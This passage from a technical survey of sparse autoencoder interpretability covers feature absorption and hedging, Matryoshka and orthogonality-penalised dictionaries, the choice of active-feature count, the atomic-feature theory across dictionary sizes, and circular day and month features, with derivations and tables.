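"Short" always starts with S, but many words that start with S are not "short". Call the letter the parent and the word the child. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be their directions in the model, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An input is either $f_1$ (the parent alone) or $f_1 + f_2$ (both). The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the parent's work the child feature takes over:

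$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x)$$

$$\hat{x} = z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_2 + \delta f_1)$$

The parent's encoder subtracts some of the child's direction, and the child's decoder adds the same amount of the parent's direction. When the parent occurs alone, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the output is $f_1$. When both occur, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so the output is

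$$(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the total activation on inputs with both is $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. If inputs with both have probability $p$, increasing $\delta$ lowers the expected L1 penalty by $p$ times the increase, and no other term in the loss rises to offset this.

Part of this reduction in the L1 penalty comes from the child's decoder vector getting longer, because the penalty does not count decoder length. Many training recipes hold decoder vectors at length 1 to prevent this. The child's decoder vector then becomes $(f_2 + \delta f_1)/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the child must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to produce the same output. On inputs with both features, the total activation is now $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as $\delta$ increases to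 1.

| Absorption $\delta$ | Total activation, free decoder length | Total activation, decoder length 1 | Cosine of the two decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Jin and colleagues prove the fixed-length version for parents and children of any strength. If the parent has strength $s$ and the child strength $t$, two separate features add $s + t$ to the sparsity penalty, while one combined feature adds $\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}$. The reduction is greatest when the child is much stronger than the parent. A cosine of 0.12, as for feature 1085, means that the rest of the decoder vector is about eight times as large as its S component. Including an S component of strength 1 in the "short" feature then adds about 0.06 to the penalty, compared with 1 for a separate S feature.

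Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy experiment. They trained an SAE with four features on data built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only with another, the SAE showed absorption in that pair but still recovered the other two.

Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied. With the child present at strength 1, the parent feature fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1.00, at 0.12 when it was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75. These numbers match the derivation with $\delta$ at about 0.78. The child feature supplies a fixed 0.78 of parent strength, and the parent feature adds whatever is missing.

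Under TopK, absorption reduces the number of active features from two to one only when it is complete, and the freed slot is useful only if another feature needs it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE that allowed an average of two active features per input. But their data contained an average of 2.14 true features per input, so the SAE had slightly too few slots. We can't tell from this test whether a BatchTopK SAE with enough slots would still show absorption.

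### Grouping a feature with the one that absorbed it

At $\delta = 1$, the two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71, so a rule that merges every pair above 0.7 would merge these features even though they no longer fire together. In the toy case with $\delta = 0.78$, the features often fire together, but the rule would keep them separate because their cosine is 0.62.

In real dictionaries, a similarity threshold is more likely to miss the pair. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing features have a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe direction. The Jaccard index doesn't separate such pairs from unrelated ones either, because it is near zero for both. The evidence for grouping features 6510 and 1085 came from a labelled probe and ablation.

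That evidence supports putting both under "starts with S", but not merging them. A merged feature could no longer tell "short" from "sun". Feature 1085 also carries the meaning of "short", so it may belong in a group of words about size as well. To measure how much S a dictionary represents on a token, one can add up what every active feature contributes along the S direction:

$$\sum_i z_i \, (d_i \cdot p_S)$$

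Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $p_S$ is the probe's S direction. For the word "short", most of the sum would come from feature 1085.

The grouping matters when trying to change what the model does. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gave for a word by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. In the best dictionaries the average effect was substantial, but the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce that pattern, because switching off feature 6510 has no effect on a word for which it was already inactive. They did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

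A mismatch between a parent feature's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without labels. The encoder has a negative component of the child feature, but the decoder does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help recover feature hierarchies, but warn that such mismatches may have other causes.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Wider dictionaries generally absorb more, although Peng and colleagues found that some lost broad features return in very large ones. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault, which they call feature hedging. When a dictionary has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, training blends some of one concept into the feature for the other.

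Suppose a dictionary has only one feature, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs, and the parent and child occur together on 10%. If the feature points along the parent, the average squared error is 0.10, because it misses the child whenever the child occurs. If the feature points along the parent plus about 0.3 of the child, the error falls to 0.07. This tilt adds a small error when the parent is alone, but reduces the error much more when the child is also present.

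Reconstruction error causes hedging, while sparsity pressure causes absorption. In the example, a stronger L1 penalty would not prevent hedging, because the feature fires on the same inputs whether or not it is tilted. Hedging also requires only a correlation between the concepts, not a strict hierarchy. If two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one gains a negative component of the other.

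To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared it with an unchanged copy trained on the same additional text. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder vectors should lose the components that the new features represent. Absorption would change the old encoders instead. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was worst at 4,096 features and below, but it was above zero at every size. In one trial, a single added feature responded to links to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

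Hedging can also make unrelated features look alike. If two features both include part of the same missing concept, their decoder vectors will be more similar than the concepts they represent. This extra similarity results from the dictionary's size and is not a reason to group the features.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, combines narrow and wide dictionaries in one. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The training loss adds up the errors:

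$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature is not. If the S feature doesn't activate on "short", the smallest reconstruction omits the information that the word starts with S, and its error rises, which counts against the saving from absorption.

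At 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and needed one feature for each letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance of the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Ordinary dictionaries also showed absorption with names in a small model trained on children's stories. A feature for female words fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 features but no longer fired on "Lily" in one of 1,000. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features, the broad feature still fired on "Lily", which also had its own feature.

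Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 100 active features and five training runs of each kind. Absorption fell from 0.191 to 0.036. A score for how well the rebuilt vectors preserve the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, fell only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.960. The reduction in splitting nearly disappeared at this sparsity, with 1.07 features per letter compared with 1.10.

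The inner dictionaries are narrow, however, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, the best results on several tests came from giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. One weight per dictionary cannot balance the two errors for every parent and child. On one test, which measured the removal of misleading correlations, higher weights gave better results, and the researchers could not explain why.

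### Penalties on similar directions

Absorption makes decoder vectors overlap, so another remedy is to penalise the overlap. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the loss equal to the squared cosine between each feature and its most similar neighbour, averaged over all features. Comparing all 65,536 features would be slow, so they shuffle the features into groups of 8,192 and search only within each group.

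At 70 active features per token, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than ordinary SAEs and 15% less merging of separate concepts (described in the previous section). It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK but more than a Matryoshka SAE, and needed little extra computation. Absorption fell by more than the derivation would suggest. When parent and child are equally strong, full absorption gives a squared cosine of 0.5, so the penalty is substantial. But when the cosine is as low as 0.12, its square is only 0.014, so the penalty should have little direct effect on a feature like "short".

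A variant in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the overlap between all pairs of decoder vectors, not only the closest ones. Jin and colleagues also account for how the features fire across a batch. For each feature, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch. They then add the values for a feature and its nearest neighbour, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine between the two features.

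Suppose a batch has 100 tokens with the parent, and the child is present on four of them. Complete absorption lowers the L1 penalty from 104 to 101.7. But it raises the sum of the two square roots from 12.0 to 12.6 and the cosine above zero, so the new penalty favours separate features. The general proof requires a condition on the strengths of the two features, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs checked. In the main comparison, the method had less absorption than OrtSAE and no loss in reconstruction, but the Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption.

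All these penalties also push apart features whose directions are close in the model itself, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Low similarity between features in a dictionary trained this way is therefore poor evidence that the overlap in an ordinary dictionary was an artifact.

### Choosing the number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the number of active features per token, called L0, has a correct value, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. They made artificial data from 50 perpendicular true features, with an average of 11 present per input, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every true feature. The one with 18 recovered many of them but mixed others together. In the one with 5, every feature was a mixture of correlated true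 features.

Mixing features lowers the training error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would eliminate the correct one. Raising L0 from a low value to 11 during training did not fully repair the features, but lowering it to 11 from a high value did.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to detect it from the dictionary itself. Mixed features share components, which raises the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small classifiers built on a few features also performed best near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many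 public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so part of the overlap between their features may come from setting L0 too low. Searching for a better value takes a lot of compute because it requires training a separate dictionary at each L0.

A better L0 may reduce absorption, but *Sparse but Wrong* did not measure it, and the best value probably differs between concepts. Chanin and colleagues found that letter features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries were most accurate at an L0 between 25 and 100. Features for rare letters such as Z were most accurate at the lowest L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that at an L0 of 750, some features in their Gemma dictionary fired too often while others still fired too rarely.

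## Testing for stable basic features across dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary keeps most of the basic features that a smaller one found, even if training can hide broad features and blend correlated ones. In their theory, a language model has a fixed set of these basic features, which they call atoms, and larger dictionaries find more of them.

### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

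The theory starts from a postulate about the model's vector $f(x)$ for an input $x$:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ atoms, each of length 1. The list $z(x)$ holds their nonnegative strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. $A$ resembles an SAE's decoder, but it belongs to the model and does not depend on any dictionary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), by the same three researchers, separates the claim that a layer stores features by adding up directions from the claim that later layers can read them back with linear operations. People often treat these as one claim, but the postulate covers only storage.

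It takes two more conditions to make the atoms unique. The first is a restricted isometry condition, which prevents any small set of atoms from nearly cancelling out. For every combination $v$ of at most $2K$ atoms,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. Applied to the difference between two atoms, this means that their cosine similarity is at most $1 - \gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, no two atoms can have a cosine above 0.75. The theory therefore assumes from the start that the model has no near-duplicate atoms.

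The condition also excludes some larger sets. Suppose the atoms were "blue square", "red circle", "blue circle" and "red square", each the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The first two add up to the same vector as the last two, so the vector doesn't determine which pair was active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that some dictionaries can fit the data well without determining which features are active.

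The second condition, richness, requires the strengths of any $K$ atoms to vary enough across inputs that no finite collection of lower-dimensional slices covers every combination of strengths. In the earlier example of "the" and mathematics, both concepts always had strength 1, so one pair feature could represent both. If the two strengths vary independently, a pair feature fits only one ratio between them. Richness is demanding because it requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together on some input, which excludes atoms that can never do so.

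The uniqueness theorem applies to any other dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly and meets the isometry condition. Such a dictionary needs at least $K$ active features on some inputs, however large it is. If it has $M$ features and uses at most $K$ at a time, it is the same as $A$ apart from the order of the columns. If it has fewer than $M$ features, it needs at least $2K$ active ones. So under these conditions, composite features can't make an exact dictionary sparser than the atoms do. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean.

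### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Real dictionaries are not exact and may have far fewer features than the model has atoms. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, called its prevalence. The tail mass $T(m)$ is the total prevalence of all atoms after the $m$ most common ones. A dictionary of $m$ features with close to the lowest possible error contains a good match for atom $i$ whenever

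$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, while atoms that had already passed still pass.

The theorem has conditions of its own:

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input | Simple texts with few active atoms alongside complex texts with many |
| When one atom is active, any other atom is absent at least a fixed share of the time | Atoms that always occur together, and narrow atoms that never occur without a broad one |
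| For each set of active atoms, the strengths spread over their whole range | Atoms that are only on or off, and atoms whose strengths rise and fall in a fixed ratio |
| The learned dictionary also meets the isometry condition | Dictionaries with near-duplicate features |

A better proof would probably still have to exclude atoms that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an objective based on reconstruction can't reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. The last condition is a problem in practice, because Zhang and Wang found many apparent duplicate pairs in real dictionaries.

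The guarantee is also weak. If prevalence falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Even with $C = 1$, the theorem would guarantee only 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 362 for one of 131,072. With 32 active atoms per input, the proof's value of $C$ has more than 3,000 digits, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing for a realistic dictionary that has fewer features than the model has atoms. The theorem supports the general pattern, but the actual numbers have to be measured in experiments.

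Peng and colleagues ran simulations in which each vector combined 8 of 4,096 known atoms. The SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. With 8 active features and a moderately steep fall in prevalence, about 94 to 96% of the features in each smaller dictionary closely matched a feature in every larger one, judged by when they fired.

Recovery was much worse in other simulations. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 true features. Only 0.42% of the possible matches occurred, and no run recovered all 256 features, although reconstruction errors were very small. The theorem applies to any dictionary that meets its conditions and has low enough error, but training may not find one. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 features helped here too, raising the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%, a bigger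 effect than any other change the study measured.

A dictionary can also preserve some structure without matching individual features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), some SAEs had fewer features than the 5,000 true ones in the data. When two true features occurred together, these SAEs still activated a set of dictionary features close to the union of those that each true feature activated alone.

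### Matches across dictionary sizes

For the main tests, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that programs such as search engines can compare texts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, at nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. The number of active features per text rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

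They counted two features in different dictionaries as a possible match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each feature at most one match in each other dictionary. A feature was persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. The last two columns below show the results of retraining the smaller dictionary with 128 active features and leaving the larger ones unchanged.

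| Size of smaller dictionary | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions at size 4,096 persisted, which suggests that larger dictionaries don't replace everything in smaller ones. At 32,768 features, more than half did not persist, even though they needed a match in only two larger dictionaries. Dictionary size is not the only cause, since just 54.5% of the Gemini features at 32,768 had a match in a dictionary of the same size with a different random start.

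The result also depends on the threshold. A composite of a broad atom and an equally strong, perpendicular narrow one has a cosine of 0.71 with the broad atom, so it would pass the 0.7 threshold even though it fires on fewer inputs than the broad atom. The researchers therefore repeated the test using the correlation between activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. At size 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini features and 66.4% of Nemotron features persisted by this measure.

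Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At the three largest sizes, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. The link is fairly weak support for atoms in particular, because common features get more training examples and might be easier to relearn for that reason alone.

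The clusters from k-means, which puts each text into exactly one cluster, got smaller as their number increased, whereas larger SAEs kept a similar number of common features and added many rare ones. Part of this growth in rare features is arithmetic, because the average feature must fire less often when the dictionary grows faster than the number of active features.

These embeddings summarise whole texts, whereas circuit tracing uses token-by-token activations. Peng and colleagues suggest a natural next test on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates. Until someone runs that test, we can infer little from the 70% figure about how many features in an attribution graph would remain if the dictionary size changed.

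### Matches across training data and models

If the atoms are properties of the model, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several datasets, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%.

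PCA is a fairly weak baseline because when several directions carry nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into one another. Some of the SAE pairs also shared training text, since one dictionary used the full collection. Still, the lower end of the range is far above what unrelated directions would give in a space of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* also predicts that different embedding models share features. Directions in different models can't be compared, so this test has to compare activations. In the October 2026 experiments, about 11,000 of the 131,072 Gemini features (8%) had a Nemotron partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. One pair fired on texts about trade tariffs and another on texts about telescopes. Both dictionaries used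 the same texts, so some agreement may reflect how topics cluster in the data rather than how either model represents them.

### Broad and narrow features in the same dictionary

A narrow atom often implies a broad one. For example, every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a". This breaks the condition that any atom must sometimes occur without any other. Peng and colleagues prove a separate recovery theorem for families of one parent and two children. The theorem assumes that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is and that the strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently large dictionary has one feature that fires with the parent and one for each child.

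To test this, they used labels from three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and six ranks of organisms from kingdom to genus. For each category, they picked the single feature and cutoff that best identified it on half the data, then calculated the F1 score on the other half. At every level, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

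The geography result is less direct evidence than the other two. No dictionary of any size could reliably detect the continent from a city's name alone, so the researchers had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in" for continents and a different question for countries. Because the questions differed, high scores on both do not show that a continent feature and a country feature fire together on the same input.

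### How the "a" feature fades and returns

The letter "a" gives the clearest example of a broad feature that disappears and comes back. At each dictionary size, the researchers chose the feature that best identified Gemini embeddings of words starting with "a". Then they measured its recall, the share of words in a group on which it fired above its cutoff.

| Dictionary size | Active features | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
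|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Across all the words in these four groups, the broad "a" feature had a recall of about 96% at the smallest dictionary size, 37% at the middle size and 96% at the largest. At the middle size, separate features covered most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". These fired in place of the "a" feature, much as the "short" feature fired in place of the "starts with S" feature in the work of Chanin and colleagues. At the largest size, the dictionary had both narrow features and a broad one that fired on nearly all the words. Recall for the broad features of several other letters also fell and then rose.

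But the number of active features changed along with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller dictionaries with 128 active features, the fading disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that allowing too few makes dictionaries mix correlated features.

That control does not fully separate the two causes. The researchers retrained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features, but not the 2,048-feature size in the table. They also trained no dictionary of 131,072 features with only 32 active, so the return of the "a" feature could be due entirely to the higher limit on active features. Raising that limit is worth trying before training a larger dictionary, but it has a drawback. In five of six comparisons in the table of persistent features, a smaller dictionary with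 128 active features had fewer directions that persisted.

### Molecules and clusters of similar features

The researchers attribute the fading to "molecules", dictionary features whose directions combine several atoms. For example, the atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog" might be perpendicular, with every input combining "pet" with either "cat" or "dog", each at strength 1.

| Features available | Learned directions (before scaling to length 1) | Feature active on both cats and dogs? | Squared error per input |
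|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | No | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | Yes | 0 |

A dictionary with two features has no separate feature for "pet", although both of its directions contain that concept. A dictionary with three features can include one. But the two-feature dictionary already reconstructs both inputs exactly, so a third feature brings no improvement in this example. The two-feature dictionary also needs only one active feature per input instead of two, so a sparsity penalty would favour the combined features (molecules) over the separate ones (atoms). The atoms become the better choice only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately and the dictionary can use two active features per input.

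The atomic theory is close to Till's account of composite features, but it predicts that composites break up once the dictionary has enough features and enough of them can be active together. It also treats broad and narrow atoms as equally basic, unlike the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues.

Molecules that share an atom have similar directions, which would explain why features cluster. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a dictionary with 34 million features lay near features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and that a smaller dictionary had a broader San Francisco feature. Peng and colleagues suggest that the narrow features all contain a San Francisco atom. They predict that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong, since the dictionary was clearly large enough. If so, the similarity between these features is an artifact of training, but it still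 reflects a real concept that they share.

The prefix features fit this account. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active, the median cosine between features for prefixes starting with "a" was 0.144. In a dictionary of 131,072 features with 128 active, it was 0.008. The larger dictionary was also trained for twice as many steps, so size and the number of active features may not explain the whole drop. Grouping the larger dictionary's features by cosine would probably not put "ab" and "ap" together.

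To break molecules into their parts, the researchers wrote features from smaller dictionaries as sums of features from the largest one, which they treated as atoms. In the dictionary of 2,048, the "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 of the "ab" atom plus 0.36 of the "a" atom. A feature at size 4,096 fired on the word "transform", the Transformers toys and films, and electrical transformers. Its direction was close to a sum of 17 features from the largest dictionary, with a cosine of 0.975. The largest components included a separate feature for each of those meanings and one for change in general. However, many texts that activated the "change" feature did not activate the feature from the smaller dictionary, so a feature does not necessarily fire on a concept that is part of its direction.

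The method treats the features in the largest dictionary as atoms from the start, so these sums do not establish that they are atoms. Peng and colleagues broke features of small dictionaries into features of a large one, and Leask and colleagues did the reverse with meta-SAEs. Both decompositions worked reasonably well, so being able to write one set of directions in terms of another doesn't show which set is more basic. The better evidence for the atomic account is that broad features return and many features persist across sizes.

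### Grouping parents with children

Even if the atomic theory is right, the directions of a parent and its child are not unique. If the child $j$ is active only when the parent $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Suppose "pet" has strength 1, "dog" has strength 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The parent feature can fire at 1.2 instead of 1 if the child's direction changes from "dog" to "dog" minus 0.4 times "pet". The total is the same, and both features fire on the same inputs as before. But if the two atoms are perpendicular, the cosine between the parent and child features changes from 0 to −0.37. The data determines when each feature fires but not the cosine between them, so a similarity threshold on decoder vectors is a poor way to find parents and children.

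A negative $\lambda$ gives the absorption described earlier. Absorption can't be an exact solution if the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent, because the parent's activation would have to go below zero. The theory allows such cases, so it rules out absorption in large dictionaries. For a single word such as "short", the strengths of the word and its first letter may hardly vary, so absorption could still occur.

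Peng and colleagues instead identified parent and child features by comparing the texts on which they fire. In the Gemini dictionary of 131,072 features, they linked a parent to a child if the parent fired on most of the texts where the child fired, and the child fired on at most half of the texts where the parent fired. To allow for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the parent's share of the child's texts had to start at 70% or higher. The parent also had to fire at least five times as often on the child's texts as on texts in general.

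Suppose a "cheddar" feature fires on 1,000 texts, and a "cheese" feature fires on 900 of them and 20,000 texts overall. "Cheese" then fires on 90% of the "cheddar" texts, with a lower limit of 88%, and "cheddar" fires on 4.5% of the "cheese" texts, so the pair could qualify. The researchers dropped the direct link from "food" to "cheddar" if "food" to "cheese" and "cheese" to "cheddar" both qualified. This left 114,762 links, including "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane". A feature can have several parents, so the links form a network rather than a strict tree.

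Such links justify placing "cheddar" under "cheese" while keeping the two features separate. They do not show that the model uses its representation of cheese whenever it processes cheddar. Showing that would require an intervention like the ablation of the "short" feature. The researchers also chose the published food and music branches because they were easy to interpret, and an AI system wrote the labels.

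## Days, months and years: many features along one curve

The theory of Peng and colleagues gives every basic concept its own direction, which fits poorly with concepts whose values have an order, such as temperature or the day of the week. If a model stored temperature along one direction, weak for cold and strong for hot, a linear readout would always peak at one end of the line and could never single out "mild". A straight line also cannot represent the weekly cycle, in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle solves both problems, because every day has two neighbours and each point on the circle scores highest along some direction.

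Such a circle is a concept manifold. Each feature in a sparse dictionary is a single direction, so the dictionary covers the circle with several features.

### How clustering found the circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They ruled out two kinds of false positive. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions but count as two concepts because they vary independently. Dog breeds count as separate concepts if each has its own direction and they never occur together. A circle counts as one two-dimensional concept because no rotation splits it into independent or mutually exclusive parts.

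Sparsity splits a concept that occupies a plane into many features spread around a circle, and the search relied on this effect. Neighbouring features have similar directions, so clustering decoder vectors by cosine similarity should collect the whole circle into one group. The researchers rebuilt activations from the features in one cluster at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 features from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three of them showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. For Mistral 7B, a larger model with a dictionary of 65,536 features, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these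 clusters and again found days and months, but no other clear examples. They could not tell whether such concepts are rare or whether their method misses most of them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B did about as well. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

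In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the day's token, moved the point to another day, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the plane from the clustered SAE features also worked, which shows that the model uses the plane the cluster found. The researchers subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the result was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03.

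However, the model may not do its arithmetic by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. At layer 18 the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. The circle was present at the month's token throughout, but it appeared at the final token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Both sets of results make sense if the circle stores which month the prompt mentions and a general adding mechanism uses that information.

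### Evenly spaced directions on a circle

Clustering can succeed for months and fail for days because neighbouring days are farther apart on their circle. If $n$ decoder vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of $\cos(360°/n)$, which is 0.87 for twelve months and 0.62 for seven days. A clustering method that links features with a cosine above 0.7, and groups all features connected by a chain of links, would put all twelve months in one group and leave each day by itself. A threshold of 0.5, as in the Mistral search, would group the seven days too.

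The group of months also contains dissimilar pairs. January and April have a cosine of 0, and January and July have a cosine of −1. Averaging the group's decoder vectors to merge them into a single feature would give the zero vector, because the twelve directions cancel out.

Real decoder vectors probably also share a component that marks the token as a day or a month. Engels and colleagues found that their clusters varied mainly in the strength of the representation, so the shape was closer to a cone than to a flat circle. If the shared component is as long as the circular one, the cosine between opposite months rises from −1 to 0, and the cosine between neighbouring days rises from 0.62 to 0.81, so the days would pass the threshold of 0.7 too. Whether a cosine cutoff finds a circle therefore depends on the number of features and the size of the shared component, neither of which indicates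 whether the features belong together.

The next table shows what a dictionary gains from using more directions ($n$) to represent points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. In the third column, only the nearest feature is active, with the activation that best reconstructs the point. In the last column, the two nearest features are active and reconstruct every point exactly, with an average total activation of $(n/\pi)\tan(\pi/n)$.

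| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average squared error, one active | Average total activation, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.064 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.023 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

More features lower either the error or the L1 penalty, but the gains soon become small. Four features already span the plane, so the other twenty in the last row add no new dimension. The features' positions are arbitrary, because rotating the whole ring by ten degrees gives the same numbers. Engels and colleagues saw this in a toy SAE whose ten features spread out around the circle with no natural choice of directions.

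The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues does not cover this case, because any three directions in one plane are linearly dependent. But if the model uses only seven points on the circle, seven features reconstruct them exactly with one active at a time, and the points determine the features' directions.

### How real dictionaries cover a manifold

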